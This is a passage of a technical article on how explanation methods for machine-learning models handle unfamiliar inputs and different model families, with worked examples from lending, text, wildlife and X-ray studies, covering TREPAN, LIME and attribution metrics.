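# Explaining unfamiliar inputs and different kinds of models: novelty and generality as requirements on explanation methods

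## What the two requirements ask

Explanation methods are procedures for showing why a machine-learning model responded to an input as it did. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, called training data. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. In many accurate models, especially neural networks, a person can read every parameter and still not know why a given input led to a given output. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method for turning a trained network into readable rules to 1988, and researchers have since produced explanations in many other forms.

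The novelty requirement concerns inputs unlike the training data. The generality requirement, which many authors call portability, concerns the range of models a method can explain. Both terms have several senses, and a method can satisfy one sense of a requirement but not another.

### From a prediction to an explanation

Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans. The model takes an applicant's income, existing debt and postcode, and returns a probability that the applicant will repay. For one applicant it returns 0.30, and the lender refuses the loan. An explanation method takes this model (the target model) and the applicant's details, and returns a readable account of why the model returned 0.30. The account might be a rule about debt and income, a similar applicant from the past, or a sentence in ordinary language. Some methods take only the model and describe its overall behaviour.

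The account is very often a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its share in the prediction. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes a simple method, called EXPLAIN, for calculating one. To find the share of debt, EXPLAIN replaces the applicant's debt with a range of other values, runs the model on each altered application and averages the results, giving common values more weight. If the average is 0.55, the share of debt is 0.30 − 0.55 = −0.25, so debt lowered this applicant's probability by 25 percentage points. If replacing the postcode leaves the probability at 0.30, the share of postcode is zero.

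The refused applicant may now decide to pay off some debt. Whether that helps depends on the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it captures what the model relied on. Some authors call this fidelity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the mathematical definitions in this literature and treats faithfulness and fidelity as the same property, an explanation's capacity to capture the model's true decision-making process. It also finds that what some authors call robustness, others call stability or even fidelity.

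A narrower definition is also common. *Properties of Explanations*, a section of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, defines fidelity as how well an explanation approximates the model's prediction. Matching the predictions is easier than matching the process behind them. If applicants in certain postcodes nearly always carry heavy debt, a rule that refuses everyone from those postcodes would reproduce almost all of the model's decisions, even if the model itself used only debt. The error would show up with a debt-free applicant from one of those postcodes, but such applicants are unusual. Unfamiliar inputs are a hard test for explanations in large part because they break correlations that hold in ordinary data.

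An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model made its prediction. If a clerk mistypes a debt and the model refuses a good borrower because of it, an explanation that attributes the refusal to debt is still faithful. More generally, Robnik-Šikonja writes that the correctness of an explanation does not depend on the correctness of the prediction. Still, experiments found that more accurate models also allowed better explanations.

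### Novelty: a warning, or an explanation that still holds

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data a model learned from. Suppose the lender's past borrowers all earned between 20,000 and 150,000 a year, and a new applicant made four million last year by selling a company. The model still returns a probability, as most models do for any input in the right format. EXPLAIN also returns its usual three numbers, none of which shows that the applicant is unusual.

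In a 2018 chapter on explanations that work by altering inputs, Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec included novelty among the properties for judging an explanation. According to *Properties of Explanations*, they define novelty as whether the explanation reflects that the instance comes from a region far from the training data. This matters because in such a region "the model may be inaccurate and the explanation may be useless". Strictly, then, the requirement is for a warning that lets the lender see that this applicant resembles nobody in the records.

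Slightly earlier, Lughofer, Richter and colleagues (2017) presented a working version of the idea in a factory setting, in *Explaining Classifier Decisions Linguistically for Stimulating and Improving Operators Labeling Behavior*. They wanted to help people who label samples for a visual-inspection system, because inconsistent labels make for poor classifiers. Their explanations combined a readable rule with the classifier's uncertainty, the influence of each feature, and how novel the current sample was. Six operators took part in the experiments. Novelty is useful here because an operator who knows that a sample is new has a reason to look harder before labelling it.

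Many later researchers want something wider, namely that the explanation remain faithful on unfamiliar inputs. A warning does not secure this, and faithfulness does not supply a warning. Linear models show the difference cleanly. Such a model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The product wᵢxᵢ is exactly what feature i added to the score, for the millionaire as for any other applicant. An explanation that lists these products is therefore faithful on every possible input, but it doesn't show when an input is unusual. A method could also do the reverse, and correctly report that the applicant is far from the training data while giving wrong attributions.

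The warning also requires information that many explanation methods lack. A method needs the training data, or some summary of it, to determine whether an applicant falls inside or outside that data, and a method that receives only the model and the input has neither. The model's confidence is an unreliable substitute. *Properties of Explanations* links novelty to confidence on the ground that a model will probably be less certain where it had little data, but this does not always hold. Suppose a linear model turns its score into a probability, and higher income raises the score. The further an income lies above anything in the records, the closer the probability gets to 1, so the model is most confident where it had no data.

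There is also no agreed way to score novelty. Molnar cautions that it is unclear how to measure some of the properties on the list correctly. Subhash and colleagues sorted almost all the computable properties they found into robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity, so novelty is not one of the four. Homogeneity is the closest to the wider demand. It describes whether a property such as fidelity has the same value across explanations for different inputs. Subhash and colleagues mainly have groups of people in mind, but one could compare familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the same way.

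### Generality and portability

Decision trees and neural networks belong to different model families, which are groups of models that share a design. A lender that replaces a decision tree with a neural network may want to keep its explanation method. A lender still choosing between the two may want to compare their explanations, which Robnik-Šikonja lists as an advantage of general methods.

The number of model families a method can cover depends heavily on its translucency, the extent to which it uses the model's internals. Reading off the weights of a linear model is highly translucent and works only on linear models. EXPLAIN has no translucency. It alters inputs and observes the outputs, so it can run on any classifier. *Properties of Explanations* describes a trade-off in which using the internals gives a method more information but makes it less portable. A method with no translucency,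 for example, cannot use a neural network's gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes with each input.

Portability and translucency both date from the rule-extraction research of the 1990s. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle surveyed that field in 1995 and sorted its methods along five dimensions, including these two. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, portability then meant that a method could be used across different network architectures and training regimes. *Understanding the data*, by Duch, lists the same survey's criteria but has "specialized network training schemes" in place of portability. The criterion mattered in practice because many extraction methods worked only on networks that the user had trained in a special way. One method from 1994, for example, used a training penalty that pushed every weight towards −6, 0 or 6 so that each unit would translate neatly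 into a rule.

Craven and Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, raised the same concern under the name of generality. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree from a network's answers to queries, and distinguished it from previous work as a general method. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), gives the fullest statement of the requirement. It lists generality with comprehensibility, fidelity and scalability as things an extraction method should offer, and defines generality as requiring "neither special training regimes, nor restrictions on network architecture". A later chapter more briefly defines it as the breadth of the class of networks to which a method applies.

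Craven also argues for generality. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some kinds of pattern over others, and a network with a special design or training procedure will probably have a different bias from a standard one. If the standard network predicts best on some problem, a user who switches to the special network because its rules are easy to extract then understands a different model, and the best predictor stays as opaque as before. The argument still applies to any method that changes the model in order to explain it.

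The thesis definition covers only neural networks, but Craven aimed to explain other models too. TREPAN requires only that a model take a list of feature values as input and make predictions that can be expressed as discrete categories. Craven reports running it on instance-based learners, which classify a case by comparing it with stored examples, and on ensembles, which pool the outputs of several classifiers. The stated aim later widened as well. Craven and Shavlik (1999), in *Rule Extraction*, complained that the field had made less of an impact than it should have, and argued that comprehensible descriptions of "complex learned models", a phrase that doesn't mention networks, were growing in importance.

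The term "portability" appeared in print in 1995, a year before Craven's thesis, with a narrower meaning than his "generality". It now covers the wider range of models that Craven had in mind. *Properties of Explanations* defines it as the range of machine-learning models with which a method can be used. Methods are now usually called model-agnostic or model-specific. *Methods Overview*, from a later edition of Molnar's book, gives permutation feature importance as an example of a model-agnostic method and the analysis of features inside a neural network as an example of a model-specific one.

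El Mekkaoui and colleagues match this modern pair to translucency in one passage and to portability in another. The mistake is understandable because the two usually vary together, but translucency concerns what a method uses from the model, while portability concerns which models it works on. A gradient-based method uses the model's internals and still works on a great many neural networks, because gradients are available in nearly all of them.

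Even a model-agnostic method has limits, which come more from the task and the data than from the model's design. According to the documentation of Alibi, a software library of explanation methods, the choice of method depends on whether the data are images, tables or text, and on whether the model predicts a class or a quantity. For example, we can ask what smallest change would have moved an applicant from "refuse" to "accept", but that question has no meaning for a model that predicts house prices, because its output is a quantity and not a class. Craven's two conditions are limits of this sort, and a model that writes free text meets neither as it stands.

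### Unseen by what?

The millionaire is new to the target model, which is the sense of novelty in the 2018 definition. The definition requires more than an input that was absent from the training set. Researchers routinely hold back some of their data for testing. An applicant from the held-back data is new to the model but may look just like the people it was trained on, so success on that data is weak evidence of success on millionaires.

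Some explanation methods use a second model, a trained explainer, which learns from examples how to produce explanations. The explainer has its own training data, so an input can be unlike anything it was trained on even when the target model was trained on many similar inputs. For example, if the lender's model was trained on applicants from all over the country and the explainer only on applicants from cities, a farmer's application may get a sound prediction but a poor explanation.

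An explanation method can also create unfamiliar inputs itself. When EXPLAIN replaces an applicant's debt with other values, it may pair an income of 15,000 with a debt of 300,000 and run the model on the result. Even if the applicant is entirely ordinary, the explanation depends on how the model treats these unusual altered copies. Craven faced a similar problem in deciding which artificial queries to put to a network. Drawing them evenly from all possible inputs suits a description that is meant to be equally faithful everywhere. But a small tree often cannot match a network everywhere, so Craven drew them from a model of the real data and accepted lower fidelity on rare inputs.

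These sources of trouble are largely independent. EXPLAIN is not trained on example explanations, so no applicant is new to it in the way that the farmer is new to the trained explainer, but everything it returns depends on made-up applications. A trained explainer may be able to use the application exactly as it came, but its performance depends on how closely the case resembles those it was trained on. Showing that a method handles "unseen inputs" in one of these senses does not show that it handles them in the others.

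### What carries over to another model?

Craven and the textbook definition of portability both require that the same procedure run on many kinds of model. Even a program that printed "because of income" for every applicant and every model would meet this requirement, though its explanations would be worthless. A claim of generality therefore requires measuring faithfulness on each family of models it covers, since a method may run on all of them and be accurate on only some.

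Even if a method can build explainers for any model, each trained explainer can be tied to the one model it learned to explain. An explainer that has learned how a lender's old model treats debt will keep describing that model after the lender installs a new one, unless something in its input reflects the change. An explainer that works from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, may not run on another network at all. The other network can produce a different number of activations or arrange the same information differently.

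Finally, a finding about one model may not hold in another. Suppose EXPLAIN shows that debt outweighs income in one lender's model, but that income outweighs debt in a rival's. Both results could be right, because two models can make similar predictions from different features. For this reason, *Properties of Explanations* treats consistency, the similarity of explanations between such models, as desirable only when the models rely on similar relationships. Such a disagreement is not a fault in the method, but a claim about how lending models in general treat debt needs evidence from many of them, even if the method works across different models.

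## Feature attributions on inputs unlike the training data

A neural network has no equivalent of the products that exactly explain a linear model. Its attributions depend on choices built into the explanation method. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no method is free of assumptions.

Methods that treat a feature as missing differ in what they put in its place. To find the effect of debt, some fill in the debts of other applicants, regardless of income. Others fill in only debts that are typical for this applicant's income. The lender's records contain nobody who earns four million, so these methods must estimate typical debts at that income without any examples.

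Attributions are not guaranteed to stay faithful far from the training data, so researchers have had to test whether they do. They have also tested whether attributions can give the warning that novelty in the strict sense requires.

### Scoring an attribution by deleting words

Most tests of attributions on text work by deleting words. An attribution ranks the words of a text by importance, and the top few are called the rationale. If the attribution is faithful, the rationale alone should be almost enough to produce the prediction (sufficiency), and deleting the rationale should make the model much less confident in its prediction (comprehensiveness).

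Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, used versions of both measures in which higher is better. Let x be the full text, R the rationale, x∖R the text without the rationale, and 0 a blank input. Let p be the probability that the model gives, for each of these, to the class it predicted from the full text. Then

Suff(R) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R))

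Comp(R) = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖R))

Some models keep a high probability for their favourite class even when the input is blank, so Chrysostomou and Aletras normalise both scores by the model's behaviour on a blank input:

NormSuff(R) = [Suff(R) − Suff(0)] / [1 − Suff(0)]

NormComp(R) = Comp(R) / [1 − Suff(0)]

The denominator is simply the probability that the model loses when the whole text disappears.

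Suppose a model classifies "The tuner broke in a week and the seller ignored me" as a negative review with probability 0.90, and the rationale is "broke" and "ignored". The probability is 0.80 with only these two words, 0.60 with only the other words, and 0.40 with a blank input. Removing the whole text therefore lowers the probability by 0.50. Suff(R) is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and Suff(0) is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, so normalised sufficiency is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Comp(R) is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The two words alone preserve 80% of the probability that the text adds over a blank input, and deleting them removes 60% of it.

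Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged the scores over rationales containing 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. The tests also have a weakness, because a review with half its words missing is itself an unfamiliar input.

### Why the test needs random attributions

Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT-base, a neural network for text, separately on each of six sets of reviews. They tested each model on held-back reviews from the same set and on reviews from two others. They compared five attribution methods. Two use attention, the weights with which the network combines information from different words. One of these takes the weights as they are, and the other, scaled attention, multiplies each weight by its gradient. Two more use gradients with respect to the input. The fifth, DeepLift, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank input.

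Accuracy fell on unfamiliar reviews, but faithfulness scores rose in many cases, which the researchers had not expected. With the model trained on Yelp reviews, for example, DeepLift's comprehensiveness score was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on the single sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and 0.23 on film reviews from IMDB.

The study also included a method that gives words random importance. It cannot be faithful except by luck, yet its scores rose too. Some of the comprehensiveness scores, with AmazInstr, AmazDigiMu and AmazPantry standing for Amazon reviews of musical instruments, digital music and pantry goods, were:

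| Trained on | Tested on | Random | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| AmazInstr | AmazInstr | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| AmazInstr | AmazDigiMu | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| AmazInstr | AmazPantry | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

For the Yelp model, DeepLift beats the random method by 0.04 on all three test sets, so its apparent improvement on unfamiliar reviews disappears once we subtract the random score. For the model trained on instrument reviews, DeepLift goes from slightly better than random on familiar reviews to slightly worse on pantry reviews. Scaled attention stays far ahead, beating the random method and the other four methods in every pairing of training and test set.

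A random baseline is necessary because comprehensiveness depends on both how well the method chose the words and how easily the model's prediction changes. If the model's predictions are unstable on unfamiliar reviews, deleting almost any words will change them, and every method will seem to have found important words. The score for randomly chosen words measures this instability alone. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar data only if it scores above random, and treat a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness.

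### Scores that are not comparable between inputs

The recommendation to compare margins runs into a problem that Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrated with very small models. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in a model's output as features are removed one after another. Consider two linear models with four yes-or-no features:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

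f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When every feature is 1, both models return 1, and the weights are the exact attributions. Removing features from f₁ in order of importance lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂ the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The attributions are exact for both models, but f₂ scores higher because it relies on fewer features.

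Neither remedy above removes the difference. The output of both models falls from 1 to 0 on a blank input, so normalising by the blank input changes nothing. Removing features in random order gives an average of 0.625 for both models, so the perfect attribution beats random by 0.125 on f₁ and by 0.275 on f₂. A larger margin over random therefore does not always mean a more faithful explanation.

The same problem arises in real networks. On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues searched every possible order of removal and found that the highest attainable score was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model and poor for the second. The limits also varied between inputs to the same model, which matters when comparing familiar reviews with unfamiliar ones. Edin and colleagues list the study by Chrysostomou and Aletras among eleven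 whose conclusions may be misleading for this reason.

Their proposed correction rescales each score by its limits:

NAOPC = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, about 479 million for a twelve-word text, so Edin and colleagues use an approximate search for longer texts. They applied the correction to twelve language models and eight attribution methods. It often changed which models appeared to have more faithful explanations, but mostly preserved the ranking of methods within one model. The finding that scaled attention beats random attributions on pantry reviews is therefore better supported than any claim that attributions became more or less faithful when the reviews changed.

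Some differences between models remained after the correction. Edin and colleagues explained the predictions of a BERT model and a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB, on Yelp reviews. The best method had a corrected comprehensiveness of 0.75 on BERT but only 0.44 on RoBERTa. All these networks are far smaller than current language models, so the figures may not hold for those models.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested a way to avoid the measurement problem. In a select-then-predict model, one component selects words and another predicts from those words alone, so the rationale must contain everything the second component used. On unfamiliar reviews, these models predicted about as well as models that read the full text. However, the selected words do not explain why the first component chose them, and Craven's objection to specially designed models applies.

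### Heatmaps for unfamiliar images

For images, an attribution is usually a heatmap. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, takes the patterns that a late layer of the network detects, weights each by how strongly it affects the predicted class, and adds them up to show which regions mattered.

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, tested Grad-CAM on about 11,000 photographs from wildlife cameras at four locations, with each location taking a turn as the unfamiliar one. They compared ordinary training with two techniques intended to help models cope with new conditions. Group-DRO concentrates on whichever group of training data the model handles worst, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that predict the label equally well everywhere. Average fidelity fell in all three cases:

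| Training | Familiar locations | New location | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.778 | 0.584 | 24.9% |
| Group-DRO | 0.742 | 0.597 | 19.5% |
| IRM | 0.612 | 0.520 | 15.0% |

IRM has the smallest fall mainly because it starts so low, and its heatmaps are also the least faithful at new locations. Group-DRO does better than ordinary training there, but only by 0.013. Training a model to predict well in new places evidently does not ensure that Grad-CAM will explain it well there.

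Scores fell here, whereas they rose on text, but the two results have the same weakness. The comparison includes no random heatmaps, so part of the fall may come from the photographs and not from the explanations. Li and colleagues also show heatmaps that highlight tree branches as well as the animal, and call them unreliable. But if the model did use the branches, the heatmaps are faithful and the fault lies with the model.

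One remedy changes the model. During training, it blends two photographs of the same kind of animal from different locations, and penalises the model if the heatmap of the blend differs from the same blend of the two photographs' heatmaps. Accuracy at new locations rose from 46.1% to 53.0%, but the remedy helps only people who can retrain the model they want to explain.

A more recent experiment shows how misleading insertion and deletion scores can be without a baseline. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, explained a bird-species classifier by selecting the most important regions of each image, and used both scores. The insertion score is the model's average probability for its predicted class as regions are revealed in order of importance, so higher is better. The deletion score is the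 same average as regions are removed in that order, so lower is better.

With one existing method, the insertion score fell from 0.725 on familiar bird photographs to 0.523 on a different collection of birds and 0.311 on pictures of things that are not animals. Gupta and colleagues conclude that explanations degrade badly on unfamiliar images. But the deletion score, for which lower is better, improved slightly, from 0.027 to 0.017 and 0.026 on the same two sets. Low confidence would produce both results. If the model never gives a picture of a pepper a high probability of being any particular bird, the probability stays low whether regions are added or removed, so their order hardly matters. Their tables don't include results for a random ordering of regions, which could separate this effect from a real loss of faithfulness.

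Comparisons on the same images are more informative. A new method by Gupta and colleagues, which favours regions where the model's response is stable, raised the insertion score on the non-animal pictures from 0.311 to 0.349 and left the deletion score unchanged. When they used it to explain an object detector instead of a classifier, the insertion score improved in every condition but the deletion score got worse in most. It is hard to tell from such results which explanations were more faithful.

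### Can people see that an input is unfamiliar?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could tell from the heatmaps of 15 attribution methods that an input was unlike the model's training data. For each of a set of small clothing pictures from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, they compared the heatmap from a model trained on clothing with the heatmap from a model trained on something else (handwritten digits, birds and dogs, or the general photographs of ImageNet). If the two heatmaps look much alike, a person who sees only the second has little reason to suspect that the input is unfamiliar to the model.

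The heatmaps often looked alike. For Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one, visual similarity was between 0.67 and 0.70 on a scale where 1 means identical. Yet the correlation between the two rankings of pixels was very close to zero. A likely reason is that the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the difference between that pixel and the reference. If the reference is black, every black background pixel gets an attribution of zero, so the outline of the shirt appears in the heatmap whatever the model has learned.

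Chrysostomou and Aletras overstate this result when they describe it as showing that attributions cannot be used to detect unfamiliar images. The experiment keeps the image fixed and changes the model, whereas a detector must use one model to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The near-zero correlations also show that the numbers behind the heatmaps differ a great deal, even when the heatmaps look similar.

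Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, the model's predicted labels and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. In one condition, the photographs showed breeds the model had not been trained on. Participants declined to recommend it, but they said this was because the labels were wrong, and few relied on the heatmaps.

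This is good evidence that people ignore heatmaps when an easier clue is available, but weaker evidence about what they would do without such a clue. A model that knows only some breeds must mislabel all the others, and many people can tell when a dog is labelled wrongly. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that participants might behave differently on a task they have no expertise in. The loan officer is in that position, because nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay.

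### Warnings computed from an explanation

A computer can measure properties of an explanation that a person would not notice. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used its size. Their system, VeriX+, produces a formal explanation, which comes with a mathematical guarantee. Divide the pixels of an image into a set A and the remaining pixels B. A is a verified explanation if

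for every x′ that equals x on A and differs from x by at most ε on B, f(x′) = f(x)

where f(x) is the predicted class. In other words, as long as the pixels in A stay fixed, no small change to the others can alter the prediction. VeriX+ looks for a set from which no pixel can be dropped without losing the guarantee, and a program for verifying neural networks checks each step. The size of the explanation is the number of pixels in A.

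Wu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on 300 digits, 300 ordinary photographs and 300 pictures of road signs, all in greyscale and cropped to the same size. The foreign images had much larger explanations than the digits. The AUROC, a standard measure of detection, is here the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image has a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit. It was 93% for the photographs and 98% for the road signs, where 50% would be chance. Explanation size separated the foreign images from the digits better than softmax confidence, the highest probability the network assigns to any of the ten digits.

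Explanation size measures how fragile a prediction is. If small changes in many places could make the network predict another digit, the explanation has to hold many pixels fixed. Foreign images often produce fragile predictions, but other images can too. On ordinary digits, another of their networks had explanations averaging 177 pixels when it was right and 399 when it was wrong. For digits deliberately altered to fool a network, the average was 466 even when the prediction was right. A large explanation is therefore a reason to distrust the prediction, but it does not show that the input is unfamiliar.

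Measuring fragility can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. The linear lending model from earlier is extremely confident in accepting the applicant who made four million, and no small change to the application would reverse the decision. A verified explanation of that decision needs no fixed features, so its size is zero, the same as for the safest possible prediction. VeriX+ is also slow, taking an average of 42 seconds per image on the small digit network and about six minutes on a small network for colour photographs.

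Gradients provide a signal that takes much less computation. The detector in *GAIA* (2023) takes the gradients from which methods such as Grad-CAM build their heatmaps and, in one version, counts how many are not zero. A zero gradient means that a small change in that unit would not affect the predicted class. Familiar images produced many zeros in the deeper layers, and images of unknown classes produced far fewer. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the detector reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted by 23.10% on one standard benchmark and 45.41% on another, compared with earlier detectors. It needs no training data to calculate its score, because the trained network already contains traces of that data. The detector in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) extends the idea beyond attributions by using features that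 a second network has learned to find in the activations.

These successes are compatible with the findings of Adebayo and colleagues, whose participants learned little from the pictures they looked at. An ordinary heatmap shows neither the number of pixels needed for a guarantee nor the number of zero gradients inside the network.

### X-rays from a new hospital

Telling digits from road signs is easy compared with detecting the shifts that occur when models are in use. A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere will use it on images of the same body parts, but from different machines and patients. Every image looks plausible, and the hospital wants to know which predictions to distrust.

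In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, two very different designs, on X-rays from a hospital in the United States. They examined 303,768 decisions per model on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each heatmap, they divided the share of the attribution that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A value of 1 means the attribution is no more concentrated on the chest than on the image as a whole, and a higher value makes the heatmap look more sensible.

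Sensible heatmaps were almost useless for finding errors. When the convolutional network reported a disease at the original hospital, a correct report had a higher heatmap value than a false alarm 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The figure was 65% for the model's confidence, measured by how far its score lay from the decision threshold. In Hanoi, the figures were 62% for the heatmaps and 69% for confidence. Adding the heatmap value to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUROC by more than about one percentage point.

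Adding heatmaps could also make the detector worse, as it did in Hanoi. At the original hospital, among reports of similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, and the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, reports with more concentrated heatmaps were less often wrong. LIME and SHAP, two other attribution methods, showed the same reversal for the convolutional network. Much of the reversal probably came from a different mix of diseases, since the relation was weak within any single disease. Differences in labeling may also have contributed, because the original hospital's labels were extracted from written reports by software, while Hanoi's came from the consensus of five radiologists. A hospital installing such a detector would not know in advance whether more concentrated heatmaps meant more errors or fewer.

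Chapagai and colleagues explain why a false positive can have a convincing heatmap. A network predicts a disease confidently when it detects strong evidence for it, and that evidence is usually in the chest whether or not the disease is present. The attribution may therefore be faithful to a mistaken model. Their test measured only where the attribution fell, not fragility or the density of gradients, so it does not rule out other uses of explanations. It shows that confidence is a better alarm than a heatmap, but does not establish that confidence is a good one.

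Attributions may be more useful for noticing that a whole population has changed. In the X-ray study, heatmaps for several diseases shifted between hospitals, although the direction depended on the disease and the model. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a simple case where attributions could reveal a change that ordinary checks miss. Suppose income and debt are unrelated in the lender's old records, but among new applicants high earners also have high debts. If the ranges of incomes and debts are the same as before, testing each feature separately won't detect the change.

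Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all orders in which the features could be revealed, can register the change. Let the lender's score be a·u + b·v, where u is income and v is debt, both normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their averages. If the method estimates a hidden feature from the visible one, then

share of income = a·u + ½ρ(b·u − a·v)

where ρ is the correlation between income and debt. In the old records ρ is zero and the share is just a·u. Among the new applicants it also depends on debt, even though the model is exactly the same. The attribution is sensitive to the change only because it describes the applicants as well as the model, so the property that makes it useful as an alarm also makes it a less direct account of what the model did.

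## Methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs

A lender that buys its model from a vendor may be able to submit applications and read the probabilities but not see the weights, so it cannot use gradient methods. It can still use a method that needs only inputs and outputs, which works the same way whether the model is a decision tree or a neural network. Such a method makes altered copies of an input, runs the model on each copy (a query), and summarises the outputs in a readable form. The main methods differ in which copies they make and in the form of the summary.

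### TREPAN: a decision tree grown from queries

TREPAN describes a whole model rather than a single prediction. In the version Craven and Shavlik tested, it runs a trained neural network on the training examples, replaces their true labels with the network's answers, and then grows a decision tree to predict those answers.

The tree begins as a single leaf, and TREPAN repeatedly chooses a leaf to split. It picks the leaf n with the highest value of

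f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of applicants and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and matches on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first.

Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of examples towards the bottom of a tree because each split divides the data, but TREPAN can generate more. If a leaf holds applicants with incomes under 30,000 and debts over 10,000, TREPAN generates random applicants who meet both conditions and runs the network on them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. It draws each feature's value separately, so some of these applicants are unrealistic.

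A split can test one feature or use a rule such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". A leaf becomes final when queries show, with high confidence, that nearly all the cases reaching it belong to one class. The user can also limit the tree's size, and Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 splits.

On four real datasets, the trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test cases. They also predicted more accurately than trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the network was right in 84.5% of cases, the TREPAN tree in 81.8% and the C4.5 tree in 71.0%. But at 85.7% agreement, the tree is wrong about the network's output in one case in seven. A user can find those cases by running both models, but then has no explanation for them.

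### LIME: a linear model fitted around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up on describing the whole model. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), relies on the fact that a curve can look almost straight over a short stretch. It fits a simple model g to the target model f in the neighbourhood of one input x:

explanation of x = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

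G is a family of simple models, L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. When G contains linear models, the mismatch is

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ describes it in readable terms, with a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word removed. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, so copies close to the original count most.

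LIME explains why a model classified a review as negative by deleting random sets of words and running the model on each shortened review. It then selects a few words, ten in the main experiments, using a regression technique that sets most weights to zero. Finally, it fits a weight to each selected word. For photographs, it greys out patches instead of deleting words.

To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words of any review, then checked how many of those words LIME identified. It identified more than 90% for both kinds of model. A simpler procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect on the prediction.

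This is good evidence, but only about models simple enough to read directly. For support vector machines, nearest-neighbour classifiers and forests of 1,000 trees, Ribeiro and colleagues used a less direct test. They labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and measured whether a simulated user, seeing only the explanation, could tell which predictions depended on those features. LIME beat three alternatives on every kind of model.

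LIME can run on any classifier, but it cannot express every reason for a prediction. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the photograph explains the label. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula fits. LIME can at least measure and report the fit on its altered copies of the input.

### From one feature at a time to Shapley values

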